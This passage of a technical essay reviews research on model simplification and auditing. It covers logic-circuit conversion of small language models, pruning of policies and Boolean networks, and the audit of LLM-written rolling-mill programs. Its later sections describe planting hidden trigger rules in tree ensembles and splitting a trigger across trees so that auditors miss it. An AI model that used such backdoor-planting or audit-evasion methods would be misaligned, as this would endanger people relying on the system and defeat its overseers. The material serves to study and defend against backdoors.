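The original in full is "(a and b and not t) or (not a and t) or (not b and t)". The only row in the ON set has a and b true and t false. The term "a and b and not t" covers that row, but the minimiser can drop "not t" because this adds only the last row of the table, which is a don't-care. Dropping a or b as well would cover a row in the OFF set. The minimiser therefore returns "a and b", which is right on every observed row and wrong on every other row.

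A reader of "a and b" cannot tell that t was ever an input. Sixteen functions fit the sample, and the minimiser returns this one only because it is short. The slightly longer "a and b and not t" fits just as well and would at least have shown that t matters.

If the sample had included just one of the four rows where the trigger t is true, the minimised rule would have had to contain t. Adding the row where all three inputs are true gives "a and b and not t", and adding any one of the other three gives "(a and b) or t". Both rules are still wrong on some inputs, but a reader would see t and could ask what it does.

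Minimisation can also create behaviour that nobody planted. Suppose a vehicle should start only if a gate is open and the path is clear, and in the recordings these conditions were always both true or both false. Minimisation could shorten the rule to "start if the gate is open", which fits the recordings equally well. The vehicle would then start with someone in its path if the gate was open, which no branch of the original policy allowed. Deleting a leaf from a decision tree has a milder form of this effect, because a neighbouring leaf then handles the deleted leaf's inputs.

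### Why test accuracy barely registers the change

*Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks* (2020) treats unseen inputs as missing rows in the truth table and removes variables that are not needed to reproduce the observed rows. This assumes that an input that differs from a training example in one bit should usually have the same output. The assumption is reasonable when that bit is a noisy pixel, but not when it is a trigger, which someone chose because it breaks the assumption. In the table above, each row with t true differs from an observed row only in t and has the opposite output.

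*ReducedLUT* (Cassidy, Andronic and colleagues, 2024) uses the same freedom to save hardware in neural networks stored as lookup tables on a programmable chip. It runs the training data through the network, marks every table entry that no example used, and rewrites those entries so that parts of the tables repeat and can share storage. For a small classifier of particle-physics data, the original design needed 4,387 of the chip's physical lookup tables. Compression that preserved every entry reduced this to 3,299, and rewriting the unused entries reduced it to 2,895. Test accuracy was 72.525% in all three cases.

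The paper also reports 72.494% test accuracy for a version with random values in the unobserved entries, a drop of only 0.03 percentage points. This is useful for anyone who wants a smaller chip, but it means an auditor can learn almost nothing from test accuracy about what the simplifier wrote into those entries.

### Turning language models into logic circuits

Li and colleagues applied the observed truth table to whole language models. They converted DistilGPT2 and the first six blocks of BERT, two fairly small models they had trained to classify text, to logic circuits. Their main task, TweetEval-emotion, assigns one of four emotions to each tweet. These models are not policies, because they output labels, not actions. But the logic circuit runs in place of the network, so any change the conversion makes is present when the model is used.

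In the circuit, each token (a word or part of a word) has one of a small number of states. In each block, the circuit uses integer tables to score pairs of tokens and selects, for each token, the tokens with scores close to the highest. This replaces attention, which language models use to combine information from different words. Rules then set each token's next state based on its current state and the tokens selected for it. After the last block, every true condition adds votes for or against each emotion, and the circuit outputs the emotion with the highest total. The conversion starts at the last block and works backwards, so each block keeps only the distinctions that later blocks use.

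The table compares the circuits with their teachers and with a bag-of-words model, which only counts words. Accuracy means agreement with the human labels.

| TweetEval-emotion | DistilGPT2 | BERT, six blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the teacher | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy of the circuit | 67.7% | 71.1% |
| Accuracy of the bag of words | 64.0% | 63.8% |
| Circuit agrees with teacher, test tweets | 71.0% | 75.2% |
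| Circuit agrees with teacher, tweets from other tasks | 62.3% | 62.7% |
| Bag of words agrees with teacher, test tweets | 65.3% | 68.7% |
| Bag of words agrees with teacher, tweets from other tasks | 42.8% | 47.3% |

Li and colleagues tested the circuits on shifted inputs, which most work on simplification does not do. They took 2,000 tweets from other TweetEval tasks that they had not used in the conversion. The circuits' agreement with the networks fell by 9 and 12 percentage points, while that of the bags of words fell by more than 20. So the circuits capture something of how the networks work, but on unfamiliar tweets their label differs from the networks' more than a third of the time. These are ordinary tweets on other subjects, and the experiment contains no planted trigger.

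The disagreement comes both from don't-cares and from the conversion discarding rare behaviour that it did observe. The conversion drops conditions that hold on fewer than ten rows of data, unless it can group them with similar ones. For DistilGPT2 on this task, an ordinary rule has to cover at least 40 rows and be right on at least 80% of them. The conversion also merges two conditions that nearly always hold together, as in the example of the gate and the clear path.

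Li and colleagues also fit the circuit only to training tweets that the teacher classifies correctly, which excludes 225 of 3,257 tweets for DistilGPT2. They reasonably want to avoid using a small circuit's rules to copy mistakes. In one run this raised accuracy from 66.4% to 68.3%, although agreement on tweets from other tasks fell from 64.6% to 62.3%. However, if a planted trigger makes the teacher mislabel a tweet whose recorded label is correct, the tweet counts as a mistake and is excluded from fitting. An audit of the circuit could therefore miss a trigger that occurs in the training data.

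Deploying the circuit instead of the original network would probably disable such a trigger, as with the warehouse vehicle's short tree. But someone who used the circuit to understand the original network could miss the trigger.

The circuit is hard to read in any case. For the tweet "So exhausted I could cry" with a crying emoji, 61 conditions hold in the final vote, and the strongest votes for sadness come from conditions that the words "exhausted" and "cry" satisfy. A person can follow this vote, but the whole DistilGPT2 circuit contains about 228,000 conditions.

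Before exporting a circuit to hardware, Li and colleagues also apply a static simplification. It removes states that the circuit's own tables can never produce and merges states that have the same effect on every later part. In one DistilGPT2 circuit, it removed 134 of 480 states and merged none, which shrank the stored logic by 3.8% without changing any decisions. The conversion from data had already made the model 13.7 times smaller, but it also introduced the disagreements shown in the table.

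### Policies learned as logic programs

*Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) applied related ideas to policies. It uses a two-layer network in which units in the first layer behave roughly like "and" rules, and units in the second combine them like "or" rules to choose an action. After training, a program prunes the network, rounds its weights, prunes it again and writes the result as a logic program.

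The pruning step tries to remove each connection in turn, and repeats until a full pass removes nothing. What counts as an acceptable removal depends on the task:

- In deterministic tasks, the policy must still follow the same trajectory, meaning the same path through the task.
- In tasks that involve chance, no action probability in any state may move by more than 0.001 from the original policy.

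The probability test is much stricter if the program can list all the states, because it then limits the change in every state. It also compares each pruned version with the original policy, so small changes cannot add up over many steps. The trajectory test treats every state off the path as a don't-care.

For policies with action probabilities, a further step simplifies the rules. It finds which combinations of "and" rules can be true together, drops any rule that is always true or always false, and records the action probabilities for each combination. Baugh and colleagues describe this as simplification "based on experienced observations", but their procedure uses all possible inputs, and they make the step optional when those inputs can't be enumerated. When they are enumerated, a rule that is always false is unreachable, so removing it changes no output. If someone ran the same step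 on recorded inputs alone, a rule that was always false might still be true on an unrecorded input. A combination missing from the recordings would also get no entry, so the finished program might offer no action when that combination came up, though this would be easier to notice than an invented action.

One of their tasks shows how much a trajectory can leave out. An agent stands in a corridor of 11 positions, numbered 0 to 10 from left to right. It starts at 7 and has to reach 3. In positions 5, 6, 7 and 8 the controls are reversed, so "right" moves the agent left. The agent always knows its position. One extracted policy amounts to this:

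```
if position is 5, 6 or 7:   right
else:                       left
```

From position 7 the agent chooses right, right, right and left, and reaches the goal in the minimum four steps. The logic programs from all 16 training runs each got the best possible average score over a million episodes. But every episode starts at 7, so a million episodes of this policy repeat the same four steps.

Position 8 also has reversed controls, but the rules don't cover it. An agent that starts there chooses "left" and moves right to 9. At 9 it chooses "left" again, moves back to 8, and repeats this until time runs out. From position 10 it enters the same loop, and from 0, 1 or 2 it walks away from the goal. The policy succeeds from only four of the ten possible starting positions.

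Baugh and colleagues do not report whether pruning removed a response to position 8 or the network never learned one. Pruning could have removed it and still passed the trajectory test, since the path from 7 never enters 8. Nobody planted the loop, and with only 11 inputs, anyone can find it by checking them all. In a task with too many states to list, the same rules would look just as clean, but the loop would be much harder to find.

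### Rounding weights can change a rule too

Thresholding rounds each weight to −6, 0 or 6, so strong and weak influences count equally. This can change decisions even on familiar inputs. In the card game Blackjack, the win rate fell from 42.2% to 40.8% after extraction. In a task where a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger, the processed policies failed to finish from an average of 3.3 of the 300 possible starting states.

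The follow-up paper *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) replaces thresholding with an exact method. In its example, a unit with five inputs requires two essential conditions and at least two of three weaker ones. Thresholding makes all five conditions compulsory, which changes the output on 3 of the 32 input combinations. The new method writes three rules, each with both essential conditions and a different pair of the weaker ones. Together, the rules match the unit on all 32 combinations.

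The method needs no recorded inputs, because it works from the weights and its proof covers every combination of true and false. The exact version is longer than the rounded one, with 12 conditions instead of 5. The guarantee applies only to the "and" units, and most of these models still round the layer above. The experiments cover classification tasks, not policies.

### Pruning Boolean networks with a solver or with data

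Kresse, Yu and Lampert (2025), in *Scalable Interconnect Learning in Boolean Networks*, compared exact and data-driven pruning on the same models. They trained image classifiers made of two-input logic gates on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

Kresse and colleagues' exact method looks for pairs of gates in the same layer that compute the same function of the network's input bits. A solver checks whether any input could make the two gates differ. If none could, the program deletes one gate and uses the other's output in its place. They prove that this leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. The table gives results for three networks, which differ in how many layers had their wiring learned during training. The starting counts already exclude gates whose outputs are unused.

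| Layers with learned wiring | Gates before | Gates after solver pruning | Reduction | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,058 | 31,897 | 0.5% | 55.8% |
| 2 | 33,575 | 31,774 | 5.4% | 56.6% |
| 3 | 35,514 | 31,436 | 11.5% | 55.6% |

The solver may be stricter than necessary. The networks receive each colour value as ten bits, each recording whether the value exceeds one of ten thresholds. A value that exceeds one threshold also exceeds every lower one, but the solver also checks inputs that break this rule, which no real image can produce. Adding the rule as a constraint might allow more deletions without changing the label of any image.

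The data-driven methods remove far more. Greedy pruning replaces a gate with a constant if the gate gives the same value on, for example, 95% of the training images. Similarity pruning merges two gates if their outputs on the training images are highly correlated, and it loses less accuracy than greedy pruning for the same number of deletions. Similarity pruning cut a network of 9,000 gates to about 4,500 and matched the accuracy of a network that Kresse and colleagues had trained at that size. This is useful for hardware, but matching the accuracy of a different small network does not show that the pruned network still behaves like the large one. Kresse and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and did not test shifted images or triggers.

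Greedy pruning would have much the same effect on a planted trigger as using visit counts. A gate that detects a pattern absent from the training images outputs 0 on every one of them, so the method replaces it with a constant at any threshold. At a threshold of 95%, it also replaces gates that respond to up to one in 20 training images.

Similarity pruning could do more harm by making a trigger affect more of the network than its author intended. Suppose one gate computes "a and b", and another in the same layer computes the planted version from the earlier example, which reverses its output when t is true. On training images without the trigger, the two are perfectly correlated, so the method deletes one of them. If it keeps the planted gate, parts of the network that never depended on t now do. A solver that compared the two gates would return an input with t true as a counterexample,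 and the program would keep both.

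## Steel-rolling programs that passed their audit and then stalled

The solver that Kresse and colleagues used to compare gates checks every possible input, but only for the property someone has written down. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write readable programs to control a simulated steel mill. Their automated audit proved three safety properties of these programs for all valid inputs, but the best program still got stuck on 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. Nobody had planted the fault. A difference of 0.000015 mm sent the program into a branch that works well on thicker slabs.

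### Programs for a rolling mill

Hot rolling thins a heated steel slab in several passes between rollers. For each pass, the controller sets the thickness to remove (0 to 50 mm, in steps of 0.1 mm), the wait between passes (1 to 120 seconds) and the rolling speed. Its ten inputs include the slab's current and target thickness, its temperature and the size of the grains in the steel. A job ends when the slab reaches its target thickness or after 25 passes.

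Two rules of the simulator turned out to matter. First, a mask specifies which reductions the controller is currently allowed to make. The largest allowed reduction is the smallest of the mill's limit, 70% of the slab's thickness, and the thickness still to be removed, rounded down to a multiple of 0.1 mm. Second, the simulator ignores any request to remove less than 1 mm, so the slab stays the same, but the pass still counts towards the 25.

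The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked in iterations. In each one it proposed three strategies in words, picked one and wrote it as a Python function. The function then ran on eight scenarios, and the model received a breakdown of the rewards to guide its next attempt. The reward deducts five points per pass and adds points for using the mill efficiently and for finishing with the right grain size and temperature. Each scenario changes one aspect of a standard job:

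| Aspect | Standard job | Changed in one scenario to | Changed in another to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness | 100 → 10 mm | 90 → 5 mm | 110 → 15 mm |
| Grain size | 200 → 12 µm | 100 → 5 µm | 500 → 25 µm |
| Largest reduction per pass | 30 mm | 20 mm | 50 mm |
| Temperature | 1373 → 1173 K | 1273 → 1073 K | 1523 → 1273 K |

The best program found over 52 runs and 730 iterations averaged 55.5 points on these scenarios, compared with 41.0 for a simple controller that Siboni and colleagues wrote by hand. Only one run produced that program.

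Readability is a large part of the appeal of such programs. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) used a similar search to produce 59-line programs for landing a simulated spacecraft, and presents them as open to direct inspection and verification. The steel study is useful because it inspected and verified its programs, then tried them on jobs unlike those in the search.

### A branch that can never run

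The part of the best program that chooses the reduction works roughly as follows:

```
remaining = thickness - target
allowed   = largest reduction in the mask

if 0 < remaining <= allowed:     # finishing
    return remaining
if remaining < allowed:          # "conservative"
    request = half of remaining
else:                            # strain-based
    strain  = 0.8, 0.4 or 0.1
    request = thickness * (1 - exp(-strain))
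```

The finishing branch removes all the remaining excess thickness in one pass, if the mask allows it. The strain-based branch does most of the rolling. Strain measures how strongly a pass deforms the steel, and stronger deformation makes the grains finer. The program uses a strain of 0.8 if the grains are more than twice their target size, 0.4 if they are closer to the target but still above it, and 0.1 if they are at or below it. On a 100 mm slab, those strains remove about 55, 33 and 9.5 mm, before any limit from the mask.

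Separate code sets the waiting time and the speed. If the slab is more than 25 K too hot, the program waits between 5 and 40 seconds, depending on the excess. Otherwise it waits one second. It rolls slowly when the force on the rollers exceeds 70% of a fixed limit and quickly when the force is below 25%.

The "conservative" branch never runs on a slab that still needs rolling. Its condition requires the remaining thickness to be smaller than the allowed reduction, but in that case the finishing branch has already returned an answer. A static simplifier can therefore delete the branch without changing any output.

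This argument depends on the declared input domain, as it did for the warehouse vehicle. The audit's input ranges run from 5 to 110 mm for the current thickness and from 5 to 15 mm for the target. Taken separately, these ranges allow a 5 mm slab with a 15 mm target, which gives a remaining thickness of −10 mm. The finishing test fails on such an input and the "conservative" branch runs. A simplifier therefore also needs the constraint that the slab is never thinner than its target, which relates the two inputs and isn't in either range.

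A coverage-based simplifier would delete the same branch because its visit count is zero, and the resulting program would be identical.

Deleting the branch also makes the program harder to misunderstand. An earlier version of the paper wrongly described the 50% split, which never runs, as part of the program's strategy for small reductions. The mistake matters because the branch would prevent the stall in the case below if it ran.

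### How the slab gets stuck

Siboni and colleagues then ran the programs on 42 jobs outside the range of the search, including thicker slabs, thinner targets, tighter mills and combinations of such changes. The best program stalled on five of them. In one, the target was 2 mm and the slab had reached 5.400015 mm. The next decision went like this:

1. The remaining thickness is 5.400015 − 2 = 3.400015 mm.
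2. The mask rounds this down, so the largest allowed reduction is 3.4 mm.
3. The finishing test fails, because 3.400015 is greater than 3.4.
4. The strain-based branch takes over. With a strain of 0.1, it calculates 5.400015 × (1 − e^−0.1) ≈ 0.514 mm, which becomes a request for 0.5 mm.
5. The simulator ignores the request because it is below 1 mm.

The slab has not changed, so the program repeats the same request until the job runs out of passes. If the slab had been exactly 5.4 mm thick, the program would have requested 3.4 mm and finished in a single pass. If the "conservative" branch had been able to run, it would have requested 1.7 mm, which is large enough for the simulator to carry out.

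The formula also explains why thin targets are risky. At a strain of 0.1, the request is about 9.5% of the slab's thickness, so on slabs thinner than about 10 mm it always rounds to less than 1 mm. Below that thickness, the program can continue only if the grains are still too coarse, in which case it selects a higher strain, or if the finishing test succeeds. Seven of the eight search scenarios had targets of 10 or 15 mm and never took a slab into this range. The eighth had a target of 5 mm, but its reward did not reveal the problem.

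On the six jobs with targets of 2 to 4 mm, the program averaged −17.2 points and the hand-written controller averaged 33.1. Over all 42 jobs, however, the program averaged 41.8 and the controller 37.2. Someone comparing only the overall averages would still have preferred the program that stalls, just as DACP's reward check can accept the loss of an emergency response.

As a practical remedy, Siboni and colleagues ran several programs on each new job in the simulator and kept the best result. Using four programs raised the average on thin targets from −17.2 to 49.1. This works when a simulator is available and the job is known in advance, but there is no time for it when a vehicle meets an unexpected fault on the road.

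### Branch coverage and input coverage

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies software testers, defines branch coverage in its *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024) as the number of branches that the tests run divided by the total number of branches. The syllabus warns that running a branch does not expose every defect in it. For example, a test can run a division without exposing the failure that occurs when the denominator is zero.

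Tests can cover every branch of the reduction code and still miss the stall. Suppose one test reaches the finishing branch and three others reach the strain-based branch on a 100 mm slab, each with a grain size that selects a different one of the three strains. Once the unreachable branch is removed, these four tests cover every remaining branch. None of them includes a thin slab with fine grains and a remaining thickness slightly above a multiple of 0.1 mm. Including that combination would improve input coverage, which is how much of the input domain the tests represent, including the different regions within a single branch.

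Visit counts alone therefore cannot show that a frequently visited branch is safe to use or that an unvisited one is safe to delete. A coverage-based simplifier would correctly keep the strain-based branch but would not indicate that the branch fails on some of its inputs.

A standard way to test branches is to try values on both sides of each boundary. ISTQB recommends choosing a value on the boundary and its nearest neighbour on the other side, because programmers often put boundaries in slightly the wrong place. Here, whether the test finds the fault depends on the step size used to choose the neighbour. If a tester varies the thickness in steps of 0.1 mm, as the mill does, the remaining thickness near the target always equals the allowed reduction and the finishing test always succeeds. A smaller step reveals the fault. With a 5 mm target, the program requests a 2.0 mm reduction on a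 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm on a 7.05 mm slab.

### What the audit proved

Siboni and colleagues built a five-layer audit and applied it to 174 programs from two searches. The audit of the best program consisted of 65 checks.

| Layer | What it does | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Code structure | Looks for forbidden operations, missing return values, unguarded divisions and similar faults in the program text | 29 |
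| Interval analysis | Follows the input ranges through the arithmetic to see whether the outputs stay in bounds | 9 |
| Specifications | Lists 11 requirements for the next two layers to check | – |
| SMT solver (Z3) | Tries to prove the requirements for all valid inputs | 10 |
| Property testing | Runs the program on 207 inputs and checks what the solver could not prove | 17 |

The audit found no errors in the best program, and only warnings across the 174 programs. The most common warnings were that the interval analysis could not confirm the bounds on the reduction (55% of programs) and that a division was unguarded (45%). The median audit took 0.05 seconds, so checking every candidate takes little time.

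For all 174 programs, the solver proved three safety properties: the program never removes more thickness than remains above the target, never exceeds the mill's limit per pass and never requests a negative reduction. These guarantees are useful because an over-thinned slab can't be made thick again. But the solver proved them by showing that every reduction in the mask satisfies them, so they hold for any program that obeys the mask. A program that always requested zero reduction would also have all three properties. The audit would warn that its reductions did not vary with thickness, but it would not report an error.

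The proofs also cover only the audited ranges. The smallest audited target is 5 mm, so the job with the 2 mm target lies outside them. This limit does not explain why the audit missed the finishing branch on the 7.05 mm slab, which lies well inside the ranges.

Random testing had little chance of finding the stall. Under the program's thresholds, a stall within the audited ranges can occur only when the slab is thinner than about 10 mm, at least 1 mm remains to be removed, and the grains are no larger than their target. Only about one in 6,000 random inputs meets these conditions, so the audit's 200 random inputs had about a 3% chance of including one. The other seven inputs were special cases chosen by hand. Two of them place the slab 0.1 mm and 0.5 mm from its target thickness, but the simulator would ignore any permitted request at those distances, so a stalled program and a finished one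 would look the same.

The requirements did not cover some failures, because the audit checks the requested actions, not the forces they produce. On 81 jobs similar to those in the search, the best program exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with four times for the hand-written controller. The reward penalises passes that exceed these limits but does not forbid them.

### The missing progress property

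Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two types of property. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. The three proved properties are all of the first type. A stalled program satisfies them perfectly, because it does nothing harmful to the slab. Ruling out the stall takes a property of the second type, which Siboni and colleagues call a progress property. The one they propose fits on a line:

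```
remaining >= 1 mm  and  allowed >= 1 mm   implies   request >= 1 mm
```

The property fails in the worked case, where 3.400015 mm remains and the mask allows 3.4 mm, but the request is 0.5 mm. It also fails on the 7.05 mm slab, where 2.05 mm remains and the mask allows 2.0 mm, but the request is 0.7 mm. An audit that required this property could therefore have caught the fault without considering any target below 5 mm.

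If every pass removes at least 1 mm, the slab keeps getting thinner throughout the job. This property is convenient because it can be checked one decision at a time. But it does not guarantee that the job finishes on time. Removing 90 mm at 1 mm per pass would take 90 passes, and the simulator stops after 25. A stronger requirement would have to bound the number of passes a job needs.

Siboni and colleagues expect to check the property by treating the mask as they did in the safety proofs. This may be difficult for the best program. The mask allows reductions of both 0.5 mm and 3.4 mm, so a proof must establish which one the program selects, and the program does this in a helper function that their solver cannot currently analyze. Until it can, they would have to rely on property testing, which would need many more inputs from thin slabs with fine grains.

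### Proofs about a program that nobody had written

Auditing many programs also exposed five defects in the audit tool. Two produced false alarms on 22 programs because the tester supplied masks that differed from the simulator's. Two others made the tool crash on some programs. The fifth is the most serious because it produced false proofs.

Before Z3 can prove anything about a Python program, a translator must turn the code into logical formulas. The translator could not handle some operations, such as searching the mask for the nearest allowed value. When a program used such an operation to overwrite a variable, the translator kept the old value. It also skipped "if" statements whose conditions it could not translate, including any return statements inside them.

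For the best program, this left a reduction that was always zero. One of the 11 requirements is that a thicker slab must not receive a smaller reduction, all else being equal. A constant reduction always satisfies this, so the solver reported a proof. The real program violates the requirement by requesting a reduction of 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. The same defect produced proofs of this requirement for 63 programs and refutations for 45. After Siboni and colleagues corrected the translator, the solver could not decide the requirement for any of the 174 programs. All of them went to property testing, where 7% failed.

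The translator had silently dropped the parts of the program it could not parse. The solver reasoned correctly about the shorter program that remained, but the report attributed the result to the original. The false proof covered exactly the behaviour that caused the stall, which a correct check would have exposed. The earlier version of the paper counted this property among five proved for the best program, while the corrected audit has three.

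A separate mistake affected the requirement that smaller grains lead to a longer wait. The check compared a fixed formula with itself, without using the program, so all 174 programs passed. The corrected check runs the translation twice with different grain sizes and compares the waiting times. It proves that 98 programs meet the requirement.

The translator now discards any variable whose value it cannot establish on every path, and it treats all outputs as unknown after skipping a return statement. These changes leave more requirements unproved, but they remove the known ways the tool could prove something about code that differs from the program. Siboni and colleagues added tests for these cases to the tool.

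## Planted branches in decision trees and tree ensembles

Nobody planted the stall in the steel-rolling program, but Huang, Zhao and Huang (2021), in *Embedding and extraction of knowledge in tree ensemble classifiers*, planted hidden rules in tree models and then tried to recover them with an SMT solver. The rules worked on every triggered input and barely changed ordinary accuracy. Most of them also survived routine pruning on clean data, whereas coverage-based simplification deleted the planted branch in the warehouse example.

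Huang and colleagues tested classifiers, which assign labels to inputs, but did not test control policies. A policy tree works like a classifier, with actions as its labels.

### Writing a trigger as a condition

A tree ensemble combines the outputs of multiple decision trees into one. In a random forest, each tree votes for a label, and the forest outputs the label with the most votes. In gradient boosting, each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the trees before it, and the model adds up the numerical outputs of all the trees. Ensembles are usually more accurate than single trees, but reading one path no longer explains a decision.

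Huang and colleagues write a planted rule as a set of ranges for chosen input features, joined by "and":

```
(l1 <= f1 <= u1) and (l2 <= f2 <= u2) and ...   implies   label = y
```

The trigger uses features f1, f2 and so on, and all other features can have any value. One such rule for images of handwritten digits sets the label to 8 when four pixels near the bottom right corner are almost white, so an image of a 3 with that patch added is labeled 8. The warehouse vehicle's planted branch has the same form, with a single range that contains only code 173.

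Planted rules can also be useful. Huang and colleagues used the same methods to make forests give a consistent label to all inputs close to a chosen training example. On a dataset of motor measurements called Sensorless, the share of slightly altered inputs that kept the right label rose from 92.8% to 100%.

They set three aims for a planted rule:

- Accuracy on ordinary test data stays about the same.
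- The rule is verifiable, meaning that every input with the trigger gets the target label.
- It is hard to tell the altered model from the original.

A benign rule needs only the first two.

### Two ways to plant a rule

One method adds training examples that contain the trigger and carry the target label, then retrains the trees. The resulting changes can be small but appear throughout a tree. The other method edits a finished tree by adding a few tests and a leaf with the target label. This increases the tree's depth by at most two and leaves the rest of its behavior unchanged.

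An attacker can control a forest by altering just over half of its trees, because they can outvote the rest. The attacker can also split the trigger among the altered trees. For example, suppose three trees vote on whether the warehouse vehicle brakes when a person is one metre ahead. Tree A votes to accelerate on code 173, tree B votes to accelerate at speeds between 3.0 and 3.1 m/s, and tree C is unaltered.

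| Input | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0, v = 2 | brake | brake | brake | brake |
| c = 173, v = 2 | accelerate | brake | brake | brake |
| c = 0, v = 3.05 | brake | accelerate | brake | brake |
| c = 173, v = 3.05 | accelerate | accelerate | brake | accelerate |

No single tree contains the full rule. An auditor who reads tree A will find an odd response to code 173, but testing that code at most speeds will show that the other trees outvote tree A. Splitting the rule also protects accuracy on clean inputs, since one that matches one part of the trigger changes only some of the votes.

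### Accuracy and trigger success

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on six datasets, from 150 iris flowers to Microsoft's malware prediction data. They averaged the results for each dataset over 20 randomly generated rules. The table shows accuracy on clean test data and how often triggered inputs already got the target label in the original forest.

| Dataset | Trees | Original accuracy | After retraining | After direct editing | Triggered inputs with target label, original forest |
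|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 100 | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.4% | 36.4% |
| Breast cancer | 200 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 47.5% |
| Cod-RNA (genetic sequences) | 100 | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 30.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 200 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 9.6% |
| Sensorless | 200 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 9.2% |
| Microsoft malware | 300 | 71.0% | 71.0% | 71.0% | 56.2% |

With both methods, the models with planted branches gave every triggered test input the target label on all six datasets. Test accuracy could not have revealed the planted branches.

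Tree size also reveals little about whether a branch was planted. In single trees, direct editing increased the depth from 4 to 6 for Iris, from 5 to 7 for breast cancer and from 20 to 22 for the others. Retraining added at most one level. In the MNIST forest, an average of 2,401 paths per tree gave the wrong answer for the planted rule, but about three edits per tree corrected them all, because one edit high in a tree affects every path below it.

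Several planted rules are harder to hide than one. With direct editing, each extra rule can increase the depth by up to two levels. Retraining keeps the depth within its limit but becomes less reliable as more rules are added, and with nine rules in the Sensorless forest, the triggers worked 88.9% of the time.

### How the solver recovers a rule

The exact version of Huang and colleagues' defence starts with a single feature. It uses the solver to check whether any value of that feature forces the model to output a given label, whatever the other features are. If none does, it tries other labels and then larger sets of features.

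This search would succeed at once on the warehouse vehicle's single tree. It would return both the attack, in which code 173 forces "accelerate", and the sensor-fault response, in which code 201 forces "brake". The search can also return ordinary rules that nobody planted. In one of Huang and colleagues' iris trees, for example, a petal width of at most 0.65 cm always gives the species *setosa*.

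For a forest, the exact search needs a formula that covers every joint path, which is a combination of one path from each tree. The formula can grow exponentially with the size of the forest, so Huang and colleagues use a shorter procedure:

1. Look for suspicious inputs, such as those on which the trees disagree unusually often or those that follow paths unlike the paths of any training example with the same label.
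2. Collect the joint paths that these inputs follow.
3. Ask the solver whether changing a few features of an ordinary input would put it on one of those paths.
4. Find the set of changed features and values that comes up most often, and report it as the rule.

Their tool uses the solver Z3, according to Berthier, Sun and colleagues' *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021). Siboni and colleagues used the same solver to audit the steel-rolling programs.

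The procedure recovered every feature of the planted rule from directly edited forests on all six datasets, though it added an unnecessary condition on two. It did less well on retrained forests. It recovered only one of three conditions from the breast cancer forest, and that rule produced the target label only 51.8% of the time. On the malware data, it returned values that differed from the planted ones but worked on every test input, so retraining had apparently created more than one working trigger.

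These results depend on having inputs that contain the trigger. Huang and colleagues gave the procedure 50 of them, along with 50 normal inputs. An auditor who suspects a planted branch would not normally have any triggered inputs. Without them, the first step has nothing to detect, and the solver has no suspicious paths to search.

### The claimed gap between attack and defence

Huang and colleagues conclude that a tree ensemble is much easier to attack than to defend. Planting a rule takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. They prove that recovering it is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known. They also point to their measured running times, given here in seconds:

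| Dataset | Direct editing | Recovery after editing | Retraining | Recovery after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.06 | 19 | 0.12 | 5 |
| Breast cancer | 0.56 | 507 | 1.5 | 439 |
| Cod-RNA | 49 | 1,637 | 383 | 1,276 |
| MNIST | 1,831 | 31,251 | 15,261 | 23,144 |
| Sensorless | 173 | 1,803 | 1,001 | 1,741 |
| Microsoft malware | 489 | 13,378 | 1,289 | 12,065 |

Recovering the planted branches always took longer than planting them. For MNIST, direct editing took half an hour and recovery almost nine hours. The ratio of recovery time to planting time ranges from 1.5 for the retrained MNIST forest to about 900 for the edited breast cancer forest, and it is largest on the two smallest datasets. Such timings reflect the two programs more than the difference between polynomial and NP-complete problems.

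The proof also has a weak point. The theorem concerns the third step of the procedure and assumes that the list of suspicious joint paths is already available, which makes the step easy. A joint path sets a permitted range for each feature, so a program only has to count how many of an input's features fall outside their ranges. For 100 joint paths and 60,000 MNIST training images of 784 pixels each, that is about 5 billion comparisons, which a modern computer can do in seconds.

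In their proof, Huang and colleagues translate a logic puzzle into a forest and "collect all possible joint paths". A puzzle with 50 clauses of three terms each can produce 3^50 joint paths, or about 7 × 10^23. The problem is hard because an ensemble can have so many joint paths, and working from a short list of suspects avoids this difficulty.

### Why one tree is easier to check than many

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, explain where these joint paths come from. In a single tree, each leaf corresponds to a box, the set of inputs that satisfy every test on the way to that leaf. The boxes don't overlap. A program can walk through the tree once, list every box with its label, and find the smallest change that would move a given input into a box with a different label. This takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

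In an ensemble, every input lies in one box from each tree, and the output depends on the combination. With K trees of n leaves each, there are up to n^K combinations. Two trees with six leaves each have at most 36, but 100 such trees have up to about 6.5 × 10^77. Many combinations are impossible because their boxes don't overlap, but usually too many remain to list. In the three-tree vehicle, the dangerous behaviour occurs only where the boxes for code 173 and for 3.0 to 3.1 m/s overlap, and listing each tree's leaves separately doesn't show that overlap.

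Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compare how hard various questions are for one tree and for an ensemble. Three of them matter for planted rules:

| Question | One tree | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most d features of this input change its label? | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these feature values force the label, whatever the other features are? | polynomial | coNP-complete |
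| Can at most d of this input's feature values force its label? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

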